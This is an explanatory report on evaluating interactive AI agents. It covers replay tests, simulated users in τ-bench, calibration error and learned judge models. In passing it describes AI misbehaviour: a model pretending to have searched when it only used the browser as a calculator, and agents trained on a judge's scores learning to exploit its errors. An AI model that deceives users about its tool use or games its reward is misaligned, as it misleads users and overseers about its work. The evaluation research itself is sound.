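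The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Ten attempts reduce this noise, but they all test the same request. If the intraclass correlation within a scenario were 0.5, for example, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 1,600 verdicts would be worth about 290 independent ones. This matters most for predicting how an agent will do on new requests, and less for comparing two agents, because both get the same scenarios.

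### The candle and the pillow

In one scenario, the setter typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The pillow is the object to use, and the yellow candle only helps identify which candle to touch.

In a successful attempt, the agent picked up a pillow in front of the table and touched the correct candle with it, much as the human solver had done. In a failed attempt, it picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion with it. The researchers concluded from the video that the agent had understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the whole instruction, which they could not have inferred from a score of zero alone.

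If the agent had noticed its mistake, put the candle down and then done the task properly, raters would still have marked a failure because the failure came first. A live setter might well have accepted the correction.

### What the test costs and what its scores mean

The replay test takes less than a sixth as much human time as a live evaluation. Live play takes roughly 183 hours per agent, so the replay test would take about 30 hours, or just over a minute per recording. Raters can skip through a video, and nobody has to think of a request or wait for the agent. With 25% fewer people, the team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month.

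Before testing can begin, someone also has to find good scenarios, and the software has to be able to restore the house to exactly the right state in the middle of an episode, which took a lot of engineering. The team compared more than 500 agents on the same 160 requests, so some of the improvement may be specific to those requests. The team planned to add new versions of the suite over time and keep the old ones for comparison.

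The average human score of about 73% is a low bar, partly because of rating problems, which the team blamed for 41 of the 100 failed human attempts it reviewed. Since people failed about 27% of the time, rating problems would have affected about 11% of all human attempts. If raters had passed all of those, the human score would have been about 84%. The true figure could be lower, because the team reviewed only failures and couldn't count attempts that raters had wrongly passed.

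Some of the human failures depended on details of the test. A few scenarios had time limits so tight that a player who didn't start at once could run out. Some raters also failed players for typing unnecessary messages.

### A setter who never answers

After the takeover, the setter stands still and types nothing. The software could keep replaying her recorded actions, but she was responding to a different solver, so they probably wouldn't fit what the agent does.

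In a replay test the setter is a recording, so an agent that asks a question never gets an answer. Suppose the setter has asked for a ball and there are two. Asking which one she meant would have earned a positive mark in the feedback study. In the replay test, the same question wastes time, and an agent that picks a ball at random will do better than one that waits for a reply, though the agent that asks might do better with a live setter.

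The test also can't include the completion of any task that needs two participants. In a live session, a setter who asks for a candle can take it from the agent. Seven of the 162 requests in a later, harder version of the suite are for the agent to hand something over, so raters have to decide whether holding it out to a motionless figure is enough.

DeepMind suggests splitting a conversation into several scenarios that each test only the agent's next response. Similarly, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, gives every model the same recorded conversation and scores only the final reply. If the models also produced the earlier replies, even a slight difference from the recording could stop the user's next message from making sense.

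The drawback is that the agent never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared how language models did when they wrote their own side of a conversation and when they continued one written by GPT-5.5. In one part of the test, most models did better with the supplied conversation, apparently because they otherwise relied on outdated information in their own earlier replies. A weaker supplied conversation could remove this benefit. In the Playhouse, the agent takes over from a human solver who was usually doing reasonably well.

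### Replayed and live success in 2020

The 2020 Playroom study, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, kept replaying the setter's recorded actions while the agent acted. The best agent succeeded 57.02% of the time with replayed setters and 59.01% with live ones, and the four agents compared ranked in the same order in both tests.

The two-point difference is slightly larger than chance would easily explain, given margins of error of 0.89 and 1.06 points. The researchers suggest that live setters may have stayed out of the agent's way. A replayed setter can block the agent or move something it needs, though this was rare.

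This is good evidence that replay works for simple requests. But the researchers left two prompts out of the replay test, "hand me" and "do two things in a row", because those prompts need the setter to respond to the solver. In the remaining tasks, the setter usually made one request and then had little to do but watch, so it isn't surprising that a recording could take her place.

Raters judged both kinds of session, so the comparison shows that the setter's reactions made little difference to the success rate, but it does not show that the setter would have agreed with the raters.

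### Two agents that tied in live sessions

A replay test and a live test can also disagree. The clearest case is in the appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which compares an agent trained with replayed human setters to one trained with a model that imitated setters. The two agents tied in live sessions and on easier replay scenarios, but the one trained with the setter model did significantly worse on hard replay scenarios.

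The hard scenarios came from setters who were trying to challenge the agent. One asked for four pointy objects arranged in a square. Another asked the agent to put "the object which is used to dry" next to something to sit on. The paper describes the easier scenarios as the original suite in its text, but as a newly collected set in a caption.

The live test may have been too easy to reveal a real weakness in the second agent, because setters seldom asked for anything that would expose it and perhaps made their requests even easier when it struggled. Alternatively, the hard suite may give too much weight to unusual requests, which would make the live result a better guide to what most users would experience.

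On both readings, the second agent is worse at hard requests. What they disagree about is how much those requests should count. Here is an invented example in which both agents succeed on 90% of ordinary requests, but on 60% and 40% of hard ones:

| Share of requests that are hard | Agent trained with replayed setters | Agent trained with imitated setters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 1 point |
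| 30% | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

If only 5% of live requests were hard, even thousands of verdicts might not be enough to detect the one-point gap. Two agents could therefore tie in the live test and still differ greatly on the hard suite.

The training may explain why the second agent was weaker. A model that imitates setters will probably produce mostly common requests, whereas the recordings contain whatever people thought of. Training with replayed setters also resembles the replay test, which could have given the first agent an advantage. The tie on the easier scenarios is evidence against such an advantage, but it isn't conclusive because an unresponsive partner may matter more when the task is hard.

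The best way to find out would be to have live setters give both agents the 162 hard requests, word for word and without knowing which agent they had. If the gap reappeared, the usual live requests had been hiding it. If it didn't, the more likely cause would be something about replay, perhaps that only live setters can reword a request the second agent has misunderstood.

That experiment wouldn't show how much weight hard requests deserve. To learn that, researchers would need a random sample of requests from normal use, with difficulty rated by people who don't know how any agent did. The first request in each session would be the most useful, because the setter hasn't yet seen what the agent can't do. The appendix reports neither comparison. Until someone makes them, the live result is the better estimate of a typical Playhouse setter's satisfaction, though the hard suite is more useful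 for finding weaknesses.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared hard and ordinary cases in a different setting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used replay to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

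The researchers compared these forecasts with results from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, which was hardly better than chance.

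This somewhat supports the second reading of the Playhouse result, that scores on deliberately hard cases can be a poor guide to ordinary use. But the comparison is loose. OpenAI measured rare misbehaviour by chatbots, and its hard prompts had already caused failures, whereas the Playhouse setters guessed what would be difficult.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the replay forecast. Replay did better mainly where the rates had changed. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model.

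The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replay test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. They found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

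So using messages that users had written to an older model did relatively little harm. The age of the conversations mattered more. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent chats.

These tests stop after one reply, so the user, like the Playhouse setter, never reacts. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't improve the forecasts much, possibly because the graders were looking for misbehaviour in a single reply. One reply may still not be enough to tell whether a person would be happy with the whole conversation.

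Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because a command may depend on files or websites that have since changed. To replay its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, or about chance, once the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

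Microsoft uses replay to develop GitHub Copilot, which suggests edits as a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a test that reconstructs moments from recorded sessions and has a new model suggest the next edit. People have already labelled some possible suggestions as good, acceptable or bad, and a model judges any suggestion that doesn't match one of these. Microsoft also runs A/B tests with users, and reports that the offline tests do not perfectly predict the A/B results.

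Microsoft found that preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissals per user by 22.4%, with no change to the model. This effect would be hard to detect with a test that scores one suggestion at a time, because a reasonable suggestion can become annoying when it is repeated.

Some researchers try to continue the recorded session by having a model play the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does this for coding agents, basing the simulated user on what the real one wanted. But the simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for in the recording, even if the new agent's work would have given that person a different idea.

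### Rebuilding real scenes for robots

In 2022, DeepMind thought its method would probably be impractical outside simulation, because nobody can put a real kitchen back exactly as it was. Robotics researchers now get around this by copying the real scene into a simulator. These tests recreate the scene but don't replay what a person said and did in it. The robot instead gets a fixed instruction, and a program usually scores the result.

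In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from video scans lasting two to five minutes, with less than 20 minutes of human work per scene. They compared several robot policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, with 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per policy in each scene. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81.

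The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with the policies' average progress scores in RoboArena, where evaluators chose the tasks and ran the robots themselves. Of these robot tests, this one comes closest to a comparison with live human judgment. However, it involves only a handful of policies, and Jain and colleagues note that their scenes leave out much of what RoboArena covers, such as handling soft objects.

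These results also depend on briefly training each policy on demonstrations from other simulated scenes before the test. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, mainly because of small visual differences such as missing shadows. The tested policy therefore differs slightly from the one that will run on the real robot.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training. It also builds a scene from a video, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results across seven tasks. In the paper's tests, PolaRiS without the extra training had an average correlation more than 0.59 lower. Scoring each step of a task separately also helped, because one difficult step can make every policy fail the whole task and hide the differences between them.

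A simulated test can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in reconstructed scenes ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But in all but one case, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 points below the real one. Three policies are also very few, since a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

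## Simulated users and rule-based scoring

A simulated user, such as the Playhouse model that imitated setters, can answer an agent's questions, which a recorded setter can't do. For agents that work through text, developers usually give a language model a written description of a customer and have it chat with the agent. τ-bench works this way, and in 2026 two research teams replaced its simulated customers with people to see whether the results would hold.

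### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each business has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy the agent has to follow.

In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis. Her brief says that she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The brief adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". The test then runs like this:

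1. A language model playing Mei writes a message. It sees the brief and the conversation, but not the agent's use of the tools.
2. The agent looks up her orders, checks the policy and replies. It can also use its tools to change the database.
3. They take turns until the model playing Mei ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for the required information.

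The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each part is 0 or 1. Here, the only change to the database should be the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent scores 0 if it exchanges the bed and the chair instead, or if it returns the bottle but tells Mei only that she will save "about $54".

This kind of check works only if the brief allows one correct outcome. The developers ran each shop task more than 40 times and reviewed the tasks where the agent rarely succeeded, in case the brief was ambiguous. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the program can still pass an agent that breaks the policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

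A simulated customer can also repeat the same task many times without carrying anything over from earlier conversations, whereas a person playing Mei would learn from them. This lets researchers measure how consistently an agent succeeds. In 2024, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%.

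In τ-bench, the model simulating the user only plays the customer. In other tests, the simulated user also rates the agent, and the two roles need separate checks.

### Replacing the simulated customers with people

Zhou and colleagues had 451 US residents play customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in total. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

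According to the scoring program, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest rate would expect 22 failures per 100 conversations instead of 36. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues think these four had trouble following complicated briefs, and some introduced themselves as customer service agents, so the lower rates probably don't reflect greater realism.

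The simulated customers wrote quite differently from people. This is how GPT-4o compared:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order the purifier was in. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

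In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person replied "No" and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking number and suggested that the agent go ahead and add three bags to another booking.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" for agents. That is plausible, since an agent needs to ask fewer questions when the customer volunteers the answers, but the study doesn't show which differences raised the success rate. The researchers measured frustration by searching for certain words in all of the customers' messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so simulated customers may have complained less partly because their conversations went better.

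### Simulated users as raters

GPT-5.1 answered the same survey questions as people did, about the same conversations. It gave much higher ratings for how the agent came across. On a three-point scale for whether the agent felt human-like, its average was 1.11 points higher than people's, which is more than half the distance from "no" to "yes". On a five-point scale for whether the customer would use the agent again, it was 0.83 points higher. But its ratings for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points.

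Some of this gap may exist because people's screens showed parts of the agent's reasoning and tool use. Some people said this made the agent seem wordy, which could also have made it seem less human.

A generous rater can still be useful for comparing agents if it is equally generous to all of them. The human conversations involved only one agent, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1 would rate some agents more generously than others. The same problem affects models that only rate recordings, which the next section covers.

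### When the program and the customer disagree

People reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures. They judged 33% of the conversations that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Taken at face value, people were about as likely to report success when the program had failed the agent as when it had passed it (about 67%). Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program's score is "orthogonal" to the quality people perceive, meaning that the two are almost unrelated.

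People's verdicts were only weakly associated with the program's score. The researchers sorted the verdicts into yes, no and "not possible because of policy", and found a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). If the 495 conversations were independent, chance would produce an association this strong in only about one in 1,000 studies. But each task appears three times, so the conversations aren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

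Much of this association seems to come from refusals. When people said that the agent couldn't help because of a policy and had explained why, the program passed the agent 81% of the time. Both judgments can be correct, because an agent that refuses a forbidden refund follows the policy but doesn't give the customer what they wanted.

For the other disagreements, the numbers don't show which side was right. There are at least three possibilities:

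- **The customer missed a mistake.** People saw the conversation and some of the agent's tool use, but not the final database or the expected result. If the agent refunded the wrong card and told Mei that everything was done, she would probably report success.
- **The program was wrong.** Later audits found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring rules. A program can also reject a good solution that its designers didn't expect, like the flight-booking loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench.
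- **The person departed from the brief.** If someone playing Mei forgets that she wants the cheapest chair and picks a nicer one, the agent may do exactly what she asks. She is satisfied, but the database is wrong.

The third possibility may be common. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 conversations with human users that τ-bench's program had marked as failures. They attributed 62.2% of the failures mainly to the user and 24.5% to the agent. For failed conversations with simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. That study used a different agent, so the proportions may not carry over. Zhou and colleagues also used a model to remove conversations with poor role-playing. One of the researchers checked 36 conversations that the model had accepted and found only two that it should have rejected, but smaller role-playing errors could still have got through.

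Role-playing also removes the consequences. A real customer will eventually find out if a refund never arrives, but a participant fills in the survey straight away.

The score can therefore reasonably be called "orthogonal" to people's experience of the conversation, which the program was never meant to measure. The study doesn't show that the program scores task completion incorrectly. To find that out, someone with access to the brief, the policy and the database would have to review a sample of the disagreements and count the causes.

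### Calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the simulated customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

They then chose 18 tasks to test with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o first played both the customer and the agent five times per task, and they picked three tasks from each of the six difficulty levels, from no successes to five out of five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with US participants.

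To measure how well the simulated results matched the human ones, they used a calibration error:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Here is an invented example with two levels:

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
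| Share of human conversations | 50% | 50% | |
| Success with simulated users | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Success with people | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Size of the difference | 10 points | 20 points | 15 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, although the average success rates differ by only 5. The simulator underestimates success on hard tasks and overestimates it on easy ones, and these errors partly cancel out in the averages but not in the calibration error.

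The real calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users had never succeeded, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

The error also varied between groups. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group available in all four countries:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
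|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, US speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6% and a calibration error of 11.7 points, compared with 39.4% and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so we can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

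Chance also inflates the calibration error, because random differences in either direction add to it. Each group in the table had about 40 people who did four tasks each, which gives roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level. Even if a simulator's success rates were exactly right, samples of this size would give an average error of about 5 points. The gap between 13.0 and 18.9 is therefore less certain than it looks. The gap between 11.7 and 20.3 is more certain, because each of those groups had at least 100 people.

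### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made the tasks too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that the direction of the error depended on the difficulty of the task. Both can be true, because a simulator can be too optimistic on average and still too pessimistic about the hardest tasks, as in the invented example.

The way Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty probably exaggerates this pattern. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of completing a task with either a simulated customer or a person. It will fail all five simulated runs about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), which puts the task at the 0% level. When the agent then succeeds with people 30% of the time, the simulator will seem to underestimate it, even though its chance of success is the same with both. Likewise, the simulator will seem to overestimate the agent on tasks where it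 succeeded in all five runs by luck. When the researchers reran the simulation with a slightly different prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level.

Luck of this kind can't easily explain the result at the 60% level, where people did 21 points worse than the simulated users, but that level has only three tasks. It would be safer to sort the tasks using one set of runs and measure the simulator's success rate using another.

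Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by the average success rate across all their simulators. On their version of the calibration error, the groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, and GPT-4o had an error of 9.6 points. So some simulators predicted people's success rates about as well as another group of people would have.

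The simulators with low calibration error weren't always the ones that behaved most like people. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and calibration into an index from 0 to 100, on which people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 despite its low calibration error, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with an error of 17.2 points. A developer who only needs an accurate success rate might prefer the less realistic simulator.

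### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't work very well. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express some uncertainty and get frustrated after mistakes. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and its calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

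Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less polite. This reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. One prompt is unlikely to suit everyone, though changes this small could be partly due to chance.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *RealUserSim* that models exaggerate handwritten instructions about how to behave, and that different models do so in very different ways. Without such instructions, simulated users matched real users' style only 6–8% of the time. They instead base each simulated user on a real one, using 7,275 behaviour profiles extracted from more than 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots.

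Some evidence suggests that profiles help. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. A model summarised each person's habits in a profile, including message length and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o then played these people in new conversations, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

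The researchers averaged the ratings over 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and compared the rankings. For maths, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 without profiles and 0.77 with them. For documents, it rose from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about $0.10, compared with $5 or $6 for a human one.

Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the original human conversations, which helps to separate the effect of the simulated judge from that of the simulated user. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the person in the conversation as well lowered the correlation to 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents. The larger drop for documents may be because a writer has preferences that are hard to put in a profile.

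The profiles may also make these results look a little too good. If a bad assistant annoyed someone, the profile could describe that person as hard to please. The simulated user would then be hard to please too, and would give the assistant a low rating partly because of what happened in the original conversation.

### Whether agent rankings survive

A developer choosing between agents mainly needs to know which is better. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the τ-bench study, tested whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. It used 351 sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. Six simulators replayed the users' side of these sessions with nine agents.

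The real ranking used about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The same language model labelled how real and simulated users reacted to the agent's work, for example by accepting, correcting or rejecting it. The comparison between the two rankings used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of agents in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator, which used the SimulatorArena method, put 30 pairs in the right order and six in the wrong one (τ = 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users overall but got only 26 pairs right and ten wrong (τ = 0.44). These rankings are much better than chance, but not good enough to choose between two similar agents.

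One cause of wrong rankings is a simulated user that approves of everything. In one session, a person asked for a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. One agent made both images, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Simulated users can also do some of the agent's work. When a program that displays a gun sight in a video game had a bug, the real user complained that it was "just like not updating", while the simulated user named the faulty function and explained how to fix it. An agent that can't find its own bugs would do better with the simulated user than with most real ones.

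Measures of realism can miss such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten, such as telling the simulated user to accept broken work or to favour one agent. The behavioural part of the τ-bench team's index detected none, and SimulatorArena's measures detected six. A new set of measures detected all ten, but the same researchers designed both the measures and the faults.

### Training against simulated users

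Developers also train agents with simulated users, and people can then judge the results. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. Two other language models judged each conversation, and their scores served as the reward.

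Afterwards, 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks. They saw two replies at every turn, chose the better one and continued from there. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores out of 100:

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
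| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. Training with the more realistic user produced a modest but real improvement (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). If the developers had tested only with the role-playing user, the two trained assistants would have looked equally good.

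Testing with the more realistic user put the three assistants in a sensible order, but it still gave a 12-point gain to the one that people didn't prefer. The judges may be responsible, because both assistants had trained to please those same judges and could have learned to raise the scores in ways that people don't value. Making the simulated user more realistic wouldn't correct that flaw in the scoring.

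Using a larger model trained on real messages produced a significantly better assistant on a separate benchmark of real requests, but using a larger role-playing model did not. On τ-bench, by contrast, models specially trained to imitate users did poorly, probably because the tasks are different. Someone getting help with a blog post can change direction at any time, so a simulated user mainly needs to react as people do. A simulated τ-bench customer also has to remember details such as an order number, two preferences and a backup plan, and forgetting them causes failures unrelated to the agent.

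## Learned models that predict human ratings

A conversation with a simulated user still has to be scored, however realistic the user is. Developers can train a judge model on interactions that people have already rated, then use it to score new ones. The same network can also serve as a reward model, but its scores become much harder to trust once an agent has been trained on them.

### The Playroom judge

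DeepMind built an early model of this kind for the 2020 Playroom study, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. It takes the setter's instruction and a video from the solver's viewpoint, and outputs the probability that a rater would call the episode a success. A threshold turns this probability into a yes or no. DeepMind trained the model only on episodes between two people, so to score agents it had to generalise to mistakes that people seldom make.

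Raters had passed 93.27% of the human episodes, so a program that always answered "success" would have been right 93.27% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which counts successes and failures equally:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real failures that it passes. Always answering "success" gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The judge's balanced accuracy was 82.17% on human episodes but only 62.47% on the best agent's, while additional human raters averaged 90.24%.

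The judge did much better at predicting each agent's overall success rate. Its predictions accounted for about 92% of the variation in actual success rates across agents (R² = 0.923), and the trend line was close to one-to-one. The actual rates came from raters watching recordings, not from live setters.

### How an average can hide errors

A judge's average score depends on both of its error rates. If p is the agent's true success rate, then

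predicted rate = (hit rate × p) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

When the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, the predicted success rate is a linear function of the true rate. The slope is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 62.47%, the slope would be about 0.25, so two agents with true success rates of 20% and 60% would get predicted rates only 10 points apart. Even at 82.17%, the judge's balanced accuracy on human episodes, the slope would be 0.64.

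The Playroom trend was close to one, so the judge's error rates must have differed between agents. These invented numbers show how that could work:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 60% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 45% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Predicted success rate | 8% + 12% = 20% | 42% + 18% = 60% |

Both predicted rates are exactly right, even though the judge mislabels 36% of the stronger agent's episodes, because its false successes and false failures cancel out.

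A judge could behave like this if it mostly responded to general signs of competence, such as walking straight to an object and lifting it. Better agents show more of these signs even when they fail. Such a judge could rank agents like the ones in the study, but it would be little use for finding failed episodes, and it would overrate an agent that walked straight to the wrong object.

### Correcting a judge's score

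If developers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards from its score to the true success rate:

p = (predicted rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening. They estimate the error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. One of their examples is a judge with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. This judge overrates any agent with a true success rate below 75% and underrates any agent above that, so an improvement from 50% to 95% would look like one from 60% to 87%.

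The correction also magnifies noise. With a slope of 0.25, an error of 1 point in the judge's average becomes an error of 4 points in the corrected rate.

Error rates measured on one agent can't safely be reused for every agent, although doing so would save a lot of labelling. In the table above, using the weaker agent's error rates to correct the stronger agent's score gives (60% − 15%) / 0.25 = 180%, which is impossible.

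Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a less obvious failure with real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models judged their answers. For one judge, the slope was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. In one of the biology comparisons, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A developer would know that an impossible result like 180% was wrong, but this estimate looked reasonable.

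A judge model's error rate can differ between the models it rates because it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The paper recommends checking each judge's ratings of each model against known answers.

### When the judge becomes the reward

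An agent trained on a learned judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors, just as an agent trained on scripted checks can exploit errors in the checks. Suppose a judge passes any episode in which the solver holds up an object to the setter, even the wrong one. The judge might seldom make this mistake on recordings of people, because people usually fetch the right object. But reinforcement learning could teach an agent to hold up the nearest object every time, and the judge's accuracy on the old recordings would not change.

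Not all errors cause this problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge still ranks episodes correctly if it adds the same amount to every score. Random errors make progress look larger than it is, because some of the highest scores are due to luck. If true quality and random error follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any gain in the score is real. Quality still rises in that case. It falls only if the errors favour kinds of behaviour that training can make more common.

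Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of replies instead, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model while tracking the gold score.

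One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The small reward model's score kept rising as n grew, but the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

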